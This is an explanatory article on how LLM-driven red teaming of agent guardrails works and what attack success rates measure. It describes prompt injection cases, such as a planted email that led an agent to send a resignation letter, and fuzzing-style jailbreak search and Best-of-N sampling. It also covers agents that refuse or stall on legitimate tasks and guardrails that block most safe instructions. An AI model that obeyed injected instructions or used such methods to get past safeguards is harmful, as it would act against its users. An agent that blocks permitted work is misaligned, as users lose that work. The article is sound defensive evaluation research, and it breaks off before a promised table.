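# What LLM-driven red teaming of agent guardrails measures

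## How a language model is used to attack an agent's guardrail

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Developers of AI agents have automated much of this work. A language model writes the attacks, a program runs them against the agent, and the developer counts how many succeed. Developers use the count to measure the agent's robustness, in particular that of its guardrail. The guardrail is the component that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. How well the count measures robustness depends on how the test works.

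### Agents and their guardrails

An agent is a language model connected to tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that plans, calls tools, acts in an outside environment and adapts to the results. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox opens the messages, reads them, works out whether it needs anything more and writes the summary. It may repeat these steps many times in one task. Everything it reads arrives as text, just as the user's request did, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models often struggle to tell instructions from data. A stranger who can put text where the agent will read it may therefore be able to give it instructions.

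In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent may come across during a legitimate task. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the instructions were in an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

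Developers train the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions. A guardrail is a component separate from that model, usually an input classifier, a model that reviews proposed actions, or a rule-based permission system.

An input classifier inspects the content itself. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) trained a small one, AgentRedGuard, for agents that work with business software. It has 142 million parameters, while large language models have billions. It reads whatever a tool returns, such as an email or a note in a customer record, and estimates the probability that the text contains an attack. By default, it withholds the text when that probability exceeds one half. It relies on surface patterns that many attacks share, so it may miss an attack that lacks them.

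A reviewing model instead checks what the agent is about to do. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one in Google's Chrome browser, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or vetoes each proposed action according to whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and none of the raw web page, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly, but it also has less context for its decisions.

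A rule-based permission system applies conditions written in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts in manual mode with read-only permissions and asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command that could change the system. The wording of an email cannot change such a rule. But many rules require a person's approval, and users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The classifier model that reviews actions in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 89% of the same commands.

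Products tend to combine all of these. Auto mode applies the permission rules, then passes actions to the classifier, while separate probes scan tool results for injected instructions. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found no single strategy that was strong on robustness, scalability, overhead and coverage together, which helps to explain the layering. Layering also complicates testing, because an attack on the whole product has to get past the guardrail and also change what the agent's model does. The developer can't tell from a count of failed attacks whether the guardrail or the model stopped them. A tester therefore has to state whether the target is the guardrail alone, the agent's model alone, or both together.

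### One cycle of an attack harness

People can write these attacks by hand, and Microsoft's red team still writes some of its best ones that way. But with more than 100 products to test, Bullwinkel and colleagues found fully manual work impractical. An attack harness is a program that automates the routine work. It generates attacks with a language model, runs them, scores them and uses the scores to choose the next ones.

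Most harnesses begin with seeds, which are example attacks. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) took its seeds from earlier research, online sources and human rules of thumb, while Chrome's team starts from attacks that its security researchers created. The harness picks one seed at a time, usually by a rule that favours seeds that have worked well but still sometimes selects those it has rarely used. Some harnesses use no seeds. In AgentRedBench, the attacker model writes each attack from a description of the software involved, the user's request and the type of attack wanted.

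Next, the attacker model varies the seed. In AgentVigil, it may shorten, expand or rephrase the text, merge it with another seed, or write something new in a similar style. Wang and colleagues consider small models such as Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini good enough for this. Low running costs matter because the harness will call the attacker model hundreds or thousands of times.

The harness then runs the attack on the target agent. In AgentRedBench, the orchestrator places the attack in a mock version of the service, such as a simulated mailbox, and the agent works on the user's ordinary task with the guardrail on or off. In the mailbox case, the agent reads the messages without being told which one was planted.

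A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Sometimes the harness can check this directly. If the goal was to have a document sent to a certain address, for example, it can check whether the document arrived. Often the judge is another language model that reads a record of what the agent did. AgentRedBench uses Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as both attacker and judge, with verdicts of success, partial or fail. When Dingeto and Leeney had a model from a different company judge 178 attempts again, the two judges agreed in 92.1% of cases on whether harm had occurred. That is decent agreement, but the 8% disagreement rate is higher than many of the attack success rates that developers hope to report.

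The harness feeds the outcome of each attempt into the next, but designs differ widely in how much the attacker learns. AgentVigil assumes an outsider who learns only whether the attack worked. Wang and colleagues call this signal extremely sparse and warn that it can reduce the search to guesswork, so they score each seed across many scenarios and add a bonus when it succeeds where all earlier seeds failed. AgentRedBench gives the attacker model the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. OpenAI's attacker gets the most feedback, because it can try an injection in a simulator and receive the agent's full reasoning and actions, which no outsider would see, before it commits to a final version.

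In a comparison on 96 cases, Dingeto and Leeney found that retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed attack. Adapting the attack in response to feedback added another 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −4 to +21, so it is unclear whether adapting helped in that harness.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. AgentRedBench allows five attempts per scenario, while some harnesses allow hundreds. Withstanding five attempts is a much easier test than withstanding five hundred, though both may appear in a report as failed attacks.

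### The fuzzer's cycle, and what carries over

The loop comes from fuzzing, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 1990. Fuzzing tests software by running it on many generated inputs and watching for failures. The best-known modern fuzzer is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), now maintained as AFL++.

Suppose the program under test opens image files. The tester supplies a few valid images, which form a queue. AFL takes one and trims it to the smallest file that still produces the same behaviour. It then repeatedly alters the file by flipping bits, adding small integers, deleting or duplicating blocks, and splicing it with another file. It runs the program on each altered file. If the operating system stops the program with a fatal signal, AFL saves the file as a crash. If the program doesn't crash but shows new internal behaviour, AFL adds the file to the queue to alter later. Then it takes the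 next file in the queue.

AFL++'s *Technical Details* sets out exactly what "something new inside" means. Before the test, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point in the program to record each jump from one block of code to the next. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E produces the jumps AB, BC, CD and DE. A run through A, B, D, C, E visits the same blocks but produces the new jumps BD, DC and CE, so AFL keeps the file that caused it. AFL also keeps a file that changes how often a jump occurs by a large enough step. In one trial on the GNU program `patch`, starting from a dummy text file, a blind fuzzer, which lacks this feedback, reached 265 distinct jumps, while AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs.

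In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied this loop to language models and acknowledged its source. Their target was a chat model with no agent around it, and their goal was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a question it ought to refuse. They replaced the sample files with 77 jailbreak templates that people had written. Because flipping bits in English prose yields nonsense, they used ChatGPT to alter the templates, with the five operations that AgentVigil later adopted. They replaced the fatal signal with a judge, a small classifier trained on answers they had labelled by hand. It was right on 96% of a held-out set, compared with 71% for a search for stock phrases of refusal.

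The rule for choosing seeds came from fuzzing too. In its basic form it gives each seed the score

r + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the seed's average reward so far, N the number of rounds, n the number of times the harness has already picked this seed, and c a constant that sets how much weight novelty gets. A seed scores highly because it has worked or because nobody has tried it much. Yu and colleagues used a tree-search variant of this rule. Against the model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best single template it found broke 60% of 100 questions; with seeds picked at random and everything else unchanged, the best template broke 37%.

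AgentVigil applied the method to agents, where the attacker cannot write the prompt and controls only the outside content the agent reads. In 2025 it succeeded in 71% of cases against an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini, nearly twice the rate of the baseline attacks. The method borrowed from fuzzing therefore finds attacks, but a harness that uses it may lack what makes a fuzzer's results informative.

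| Part of the cycle | AFL | Attack harness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Sample input files | Example attacks, or a description of the scenario |
| Variation | Blind edits to bytes | Rewriting by the attacker model |
| Execution | Hundreds of runs a second | One agent task per attempt |
| Sign of progress | A jump in the code not seen before | The judge's verdict or comments, sometimes the agent's reasoning |
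| Sign of success | A fatal signal | The judge's opinion, or a check of the environment |
| Same input twice | Usually the same behaviour | Possibly different behaviour |

The most serious gap between AFL and these attacks is in how they detect progress. AFL can use inputs that don't crash the program, because each new jump in the code shows that an input has reached something new. GPTFUZZER discards every template that fails, even one that nearly succeeded. AgentVigil gives a bonus for "coverage", but it counts scenarios broken rather than code reached, and a guardrail has no list of branches that would show which parts remain untested.

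A crash is also much more reliable evidence than a judge's verdict. Yu and colleagues admit that their judge misclassified some answers, typically ones that people also found hard to classify. Crashes are usually reproducible too. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* includes a "stability" figure for how consistently the program behaves on identical input, and most targets score 100%. A language model that samples its words at random can fall for an attack once and resist it the next time. AFL also has a rule for telling crashes apart, which counts a crash as distinct if its run includes a jump that no earlier crash had, or lacks one that all of them had. Without such a trace, forty successful attacks could all exploit the same weakness or each exploit a different one.

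A harness makes attempts much more slowly than a fuzzer, because each attempt is a whole task for an agent. The AFL++ documentation recommends more than 500 runs a second and says to expect most jobs to last days or weeks. AFL can find bugs with nearly blind edits because it tries so many. A harness depends instead on the attacker model's skill, so the model's limits also limit what the test can find.

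### An example, and three things it might show

In an invented example, a developer has built an email agent that reads a person's inbox, drafts replies and can forward attachments. A guardrail checks incoming messages and the agent's proposed actions. The developer writes 50 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary task for the agent, such as summarising the week's mail, with a harmful goal for the attacker, such as having an attachment sent to a stranger. A harness makes 20 attempts per scenario against the agent and guardrail together, continuing even after one succeeds. Of the 1,000 attempts, 40 succeed, all in just 5 of the 50 scenarios.

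The attack success rate is the share judged successful, which is 4% of attempts or 10% of scenarios. What can the developer conclude from this, and what could they have concluded from a rate of zero?

The safest conclusion is that a specific attack text works against a specific system. A single success is enough to establish this, provided the judge was right and the mock mailbox behaves like a real one. The developer can check by reading the record and running the attack again. The conclusion holds no matter how weak the attacker model was or how oddly the developer chose the scenarios. With zero successes, the developer can't draw a conclusion of this kind.

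How often this attacker succeeds depends on the whole setup, which here means this attacker model, with these seeds, on these scenarios, for 20 attempts each. Yu and colleagues got a different success rate when they changed only the rule for picking seeds. The rate is still useful if the setup stays fixed. According to Parker, Chrome's engineers use their attack success rate as immediate feedback on each change they make, to catch a defence that has got worse. For that purpose, the attacker doesn't have to resemble a real criminal, as long as it stays the same and succeeds often enough for a change to show.

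A test in which no attack succeeds gives little assurance that no attacker will succeed. Before running their harness, Yu and colleagues tried all 77 human-written templates on each of the 100 questions against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and for 46 questions every template failed. The harness then started from the same 77 templates, with up to 500 queries per question, and succeeded on 43 of those 46.

A more recent result of zero is better evidence than that one, but it still needs careful interpretation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But with auto mode off and no other safeguard in its place, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts, so the guardrail had almost nothing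 left to stop. The result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and the testers' use of attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the auto mode classifier directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

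Both results can be correct, because the targets and the attackers differed. Neither could show that no attacker will succeed, since a count covers only the attempts somebody made. Support for that claim has to come from how the agent is built. An email agent with no tool for sending mail cannot email anybody's tax documents to a stranger, whatever it reads. The developer's agent does need to send mail, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection against such agents is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

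## What an attack success rate estimates

In one test of the email agent, attacks succeeded in 4% of attempts and 10% of scenarios. Both attack success rates (ASRs) are correct, but the developer has to know what quantity each one estimates before using it to measure the guardrail.

### The quantity behind the count

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens an attack success rate (ASR) to the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors care about the survival rate because of what it implies for patients outside the trial. An ASR likewise matters because of what it implies about attacks nobody has run yet.

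The tester needs a threat model to specify which attacks the attack success rate (ASR) covers. The model has three parts. The success criteria define which behaviour counts as a successful attack. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The attack conditions cover everything else, including the method, the attacker's knowledge and resources, and the number of tries. Once all three are fixed, an attack has a definite probability of success, α. The ASR estimates α using the scenarios and judge available to the tester.

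For the email agent, α might be the probability, averaged over the goals of real thieves, that this harness gets an attachment sent to a stranger within 20 attempts. The 50 scenarios stand in for those goals, but the developer made them up, so nobody knows how representative they are.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, a new drug's two-year survival rate is not a meaningful comparison with an old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own quantity. Running more attempts narrows the confidence interval but does not make up for failing either condition. A red team that only wants examples of bad behaviour does not need to meet these conditions.

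An attack success rate can be invalid because the test requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, which its compilers had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One is a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests under "political activities", only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The compilers reported success rates above 80% in that category and concluded that OpenAI's models were vulnerable, but they had largely measured the models' willingness to answer ordinary questions.

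### Where testers draw the line

Researchers tend to take less care over success criteria than over attack methods. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Five papers developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

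Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the result could hurt anyone, two questions that these definitions tend to mix. In their example, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases records a success because it finds none, though a person considering harm may well record a failure.

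Testers disagree about how far an agent must go for an attack to count as a success, even though actions such as sending an email should be easier to judge. The judge's instructions in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) accept any step towards the attacker's goal, or even a commitment to pursue it. *SecInfer* (2025) counts a success when the agent calls the tool the attacker specified. The strict criterion in *Render Before Reading* (2026) requires the completed goal with the right details, so a transfer to the wrong account is a failure. Both *SecInfer* and *Render Before Reading* use version 1.2.1 of the AgentDojo benchmark, so a reader could easily mistake their ASRs for the same measurement. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which one judge checked for the harmful tool call and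 another checked the agent's visible reply, for instance to see whether it concealed the injection from the user.

Suppose the email agent falls for an attack and emails the stranger but attaches the wrong file. A tester who counts tool calls records a success, while one who requires the right attachment records a failure. The lenient count is more useful to a developer working on the guardrail, because the guardrail let a hijacked agent email a stranger and only luck protected the file. An insurer estimating losses would have reason to prefer the strict count.

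The instructions in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also require the judge to give a score of 1 or 2 when the attacker model refuses to write an injection. A tester who counts these refusals as failed attacks credits the target with resisting injections that were never written.

### One try or many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

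1 − (1 − p)^k

ASR@k is the share of scenarios with at least one success within k attempts. It never falls as k grows, and it can rise quickly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 20 attempts and 98% in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for the established method GCG. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and samples eight answers under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picks the worst of these 392 answers, and the judge evaluates only that one. GCG takes 500 steps to optimise a string of characters that is added to the request, but Huang and colleagues sampled only one answer, using the final string. The 89% therefore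 estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more even comparison would have tried 392 of GCG's 500 intermediate strings.

They also tested whether the settings themselves weakened the model. For each of 100 requests, they drew 49 answers at every setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), but ASR@49 climbed with temperature. Extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

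In a further experiment, they sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 requests described above, unmodified, from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But anyone who reports a sophisticated attack's ASR@50 should first show that it beats sampling 50 answers to the unmodified request.

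If every attempt on the email agent had a 4% chance of success, 20 attempts per scenario would break about 56% of scenarios, or 28 of the 50. The harness broke 5. In those five, it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on average, and in the other 45 it never succeeded. The weakness is therefore concentrated in a few scenarios, and the developer should look for what they have in common, perhaps one tool or one kind of attachment.

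It is harder to say how safe the other 45 are. The table gives the expected ASR@k under three assumptions, each with a single-attempt success rate of about 4%.

| Attempts per scenario | All 50 scenarios at 4% | Five at 40%, 45 at zero | Five at 40%, 45 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 20 | 56% | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 67% |

The developer's result rules out the uniform case but can hardly tell the other two apart. With a chance of 0.1% per attempt, 900 attempts on the 45 scenarios would still produce no success about 41% of the time. An attacker who can afford 1,000 emails would notice the difference. (The formula treats attempts as independent. A harness that learns from its failures breaks that assumption, so these are rough figures for a harness that doesn't.)

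Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the bottom row of such a table from the upper ones. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N this leads to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C·N^(−a)

where C and a depend on the shape of the curve, and a is small when many requests have chances close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first try and overtook it by the fifteenth.

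The formula's predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, because a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for chat models but fails for an agent that lacks the tool an attack needs.

Success rates vary as much between individual attack texts as between scenarios. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks on a simulated application and ran each one 50 times, with GPT-4o as attacker model, target and judge. Most attacks had success rates near zero, while a minority succeeded much more often. The usual ASR, with one try per attack, estimates the average of that distribution, so it cannot distinguish a few reliable attacks from many weak ones. Reliable attacks are the more urgent problem because criminals can copy them.

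ASR can also be reported for only the best attack, chosen after the results are in. Yu and colleagues reported an ASR of 60% for GPTFUZZER's best single template against Llama-2-7B-Chat, measured on the same questions used to select that template. This figure estimates neither a typical template's success rate nor the share of questions for which at least one template works.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the rate

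A judge can miss real successes and can mistake failures for successes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts. If a share α of attempts really succeeds, the judge counts TPR·α of them. It also wrongly counts a share FPR of the remaining 1 − α. Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

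Suppose a strong guardrail lets 1% of attacks through, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. In 1,000 attempts, 10 attacks succeed, and the judge counts 9 of them. It also counts about 50 of the 990 failed attacks as successes. The measured ASR is therefore about 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false positives.

If the developer halves the real rate, the measured rate falls only from 5.9% to 5.4%. Even a perfect guardrail would score 5%. A guardrail that lets half of all attacks through would score 47.5%, which is close enough to the real 50% for most purposes. The same judge can therefore be adequate for measuring a weak guardrail but almost useless for measuring a strong one.

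Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the crossover is at one third. They recommend a correction that comes from solving the formula for α:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This turns 5.85% back into 1%. But the tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from human-labelled examples, and errors in those estimates carry into the corrected rate. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 hand-labelled failures would leave an uncertainty of about 3.5 percentage points either side of that 1%, even if the test had unlimited attempts. Reducing the uncertainty to half a point would take roughly 10,000. For a strong guardrail, having a person read all 59 or so recorded successes and remove the false ones is much less work. This doesn't recover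 the successes the judge missed, but at this TPR they matter far less.

Real judges make errors of this size. Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two Llama models and had eight judges score the same answers. For one attack, the first author also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successes, an ASR of 4.6%. The counts for four of the judges follow.

| Judge | Labelled successes recognised (of 48) | Labelled failures counted as successes (of 992) | Measured ASR |
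|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of these four, OpenAI's filter comes closest to the human rate, but only because its errors largely cancel out. It missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly counted 45 other responses as successes, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. An ASR close to the human rate is therefore poor evidence that the judge is accurate. One person assigned the labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference rather than as the truth, but no plausible relabelling would make that filter accurate.

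Such errors can also reverse a comparison. The human labels showed little difference between the two models (4.2% and 5.0%), but the HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable (4.4% to 1.9%) and OpenAI's filter rated Llama-3 more vulnerable (7.7% to 3.5%). This can happen even when the same judge scores both targets and is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are more often misses on the first system and more often false alarms on the second.

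The more attempts a scenario gets, the more likely a false positive is to count as a success. If a judge has a 5% FPR and errs independently each time, 20 attempts per scenario will produce at least one recorded success in about 64% of scenarios, even if nothing can get past the guardrail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) reports a real example, based on 6,642 human labels of answers from four chat models under five attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request until the judge flags an answer. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for false positives.

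They also found that common judges did little better than chance, but people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges would do much better on a sample full of plain refusals, though it is the flagged answers that determine an ASR.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. Two people checked 400 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful, and the false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single tries. Most successful runs contained several harmful answers, so one wrong verdict did not change the outcome. Both results make sense if the effect of a false positive depends on how strong the target is. A false positive makes no difference when a weak target already yields many real successes, but it may be the only recorded success in a scenario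 with a strong guardrail.

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, tested four attacks on five chat models and counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten verdicts of "harmful" in a row. ASRs were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The ASR of PAIR, an attack in which an attacker model refines its request after each failure, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change. The drop vanished when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from randomness in the judge's verdicts. These figures are rough because the paper describes its test set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another, and with ten prompts, one changed verdict would move the ASR by 10 points.

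Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes it consistent, but not necessarily correct. A tester should not require the attack itself to succeed ten times in a row, because an injection that hijacks the email agent one time in ten is still a real threat when the attacker can send ten emails.

The email agent's developer can avoid most of these problems by checking the mock mailbox for the forwarded attachment. The pattern of results is also evidence against random false alarms. If the judge had raised them in 5% of attempts, each scenario would have had about one, but 45 scenarios had none. The judge may still misread something particular to the other five, and reading a few of those 40 records would show whether it does.

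### What happened at the guardrail

Even with a perfect judge of harm, a developer could not tell from a single ASR what the guardrail had contributed. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) criticises the metric for this reason and describes a scheme that separates four results: the model refuses, malicious content gets partly through, a layer around the agent intercepts the action, or the attack penetrates completely.

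For a guardrail, the tester needs to know whether the attack got past it, whether the agent then complied, and whether the agent completed the harm. A separate run on ordinary tasks should show how much legitimate work the guardrail blocks. With an input classifier, which acts before the agent reads anything, the rate of completed harm is

P(bypassed) × P(agent complies, once bypassed) × P(agent finishes, once it complies)

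A guardrail that reviews proposed actions acts after the agent has complied. This changes the order of the steps, but the attack success rate is still a product. Very different systems can have the same product, as these invented figures show.

| System | Attacks that bypass the guardrail | Agent then complies | Agent then finishes | Harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak guardrail, capable and resistant agent | 80% | 1% | 90% | 0.7% |
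| Weak guardrail, gullible and clumsy agent | 80% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Strong guardrail, gullible and capable agent | 1% | 80% | 90% | 0.7% |

In the top row, the guardrail stops only one attack in five, but the agent's own trained resistance hides this weakness. Anthropic's test of auto mode came close to this situation, since its latest models resisted nearly every attack with the guardrail off. In the middle row, the agent tries to obey the attacker but usually fails to complete the task. If the developer replaces it with an agent that is just as easy to fool but completes 90% of the tasks it starts, completed harm rises from 0.7% to 43% with no change to the guardrail. A low rate of completed harm may therefore last only until the next model upgrade.

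Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured bypass and harm separately in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They attached six guardrails to a simulated household robot that planned its actions with GPT-4o. They attacked it with five methods built on 300 dangerous instructions and also gave it 300 safe tasks. Llama Guard and EMBGuard, both classifiers, appear below in the versions that check the robot's written plan.

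| Guardrail | Bypassed | Harm completed | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

With no guardrail at all, more than half of the attacks led to no harm. Some of them must have failed because the robot couldn't carry out the task, since it also failed at 35% of its safe tasks. With AgentSpec, the harm rate was 35.6%, but AgentSpec intervened in only about a fifth of attacks, so it did not stop most of the nearly two thirds that led to no harm.

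A guardrail called RoboGuard shows a wider gap. Attacks bypassed it 82% of the time, yet only 24% ended in harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RoboGuard sending rejected plans back to the robot for revision. But if a bypass means that the guardrail never intervened, as they define it, RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of cases, while harm fell by 24 points. Part of the fall must then have another cause, which can't be identified from either rate.

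An agent can also look safe because it does nothing. *Render Before Reading* reports an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. The researchers read the records and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. It did so less often after they told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Hesitating over an unclear payment is sensible, but the attack may resume if a user answers the agent's question, and a test without such a user will not detect this.

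Testers can detect inaction by also measuring useful work. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, both when it is under attack and when it is not. In one of its benchmarks, an email assistant summarises messages, and the attack is an injection meant to make it write to the attacker. This benchmark originally recorded only whether the attack succeeded, so an assistant that never replied would have had a perfect score. The researchers also had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check whether the summary covered every relevant email.

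RoboSafe had by far the lowest bypass and harm rates in the robot study, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. Across the whole table, the guardrails that stopped more attacks also blocked more safe instructions. An ASR reported without a false positive rate may therefore reflect only how readily the guardrail blocks instructions, safe or unsafe.

False alarms accumulate the same way attacks do, so a false positive rate that looks negligible per action can still interrupt many tasks. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and the email agent takes 20 actions to deal with a week's mail, the chance of at least one needless interruption is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

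## What a weaker attacker's success or failure shows

The attacker model is often much weaker than the agent it attacks, because small models are cheap to run. Suppose the email agent's developer used such a model to get the earlier result, in which attacks succeeded in 5 of the 50 scenarios. The 5 successes and the 45 failures provide very different evidence.

### What a failure is worth

Each verified success proves that its scenario has a weakness that anyone who can run a small model could find. So at least 10% of the scenarios are breakable, and further testing can only raise that figure.

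A failure may mean that the scenario has no weakness or that the attacker missed it. How far it should reassure the developer depends on the test's detection power, d, the probability that the test finds a weakness if one exists. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the scenario has a weakness. If the judge raises no false alarms, every attack on a sound scenario fails, while a test of a weak scenario fails with probability 1 − d. Bayes' rule then gives

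P(weakness, given a failed test) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p at 50% and a power of 5%, this is 0.475 / 0.975, or about 49%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. With a power of 90%, it is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

| Detection power | Chance of a weakness after a failed test, starting from 50% | The same, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
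| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

For an agent that reads strangers' email and can send attachments, 90% is probably the more realistic starting point, and even a good test then leaves the question largely unresolved.

Repeating a weak test helps less than it seems to, because the same attacker model tends to miss the same things each time. If 20 tests each had an independent 5% chance of finding the weakness, together they would find it 64% of the time. Repeated tests with one model are far from independent, so their combined chance is lower.

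The developer can estimate the harness's detection power by planting weaknesses in the guardrail. They make 20 copies and damage each in a known way, for instance by switching off one check or retraining the classifier without one family of attacks. They then run the harness on every copy without giving it any information about the changes. If it finds the planted weakness in 18 of the 20 copies, its power is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. If it finds only one, its power is about 5% and very probably below 25%. Ground-truth benchmarks for fuzzers use the same idea. The estimate holds only for weaknesses like the planted ones, which are limited to those the developer can think of.

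A stronger attacker can also supply the known weaknesses. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran attackers of different strengths against the same agents in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Each of their 100 scenarios gives the agent an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it call one unrelated tool with exactly the right details. The harness runs 16 copies of the attacker model in teams of two, which share notes and see each other's best attempts. The researchers switched off all defences outside the agent's model, so the attacks targeted the model alone. The table shows how many scenarios each attacker broke within 150 queries.

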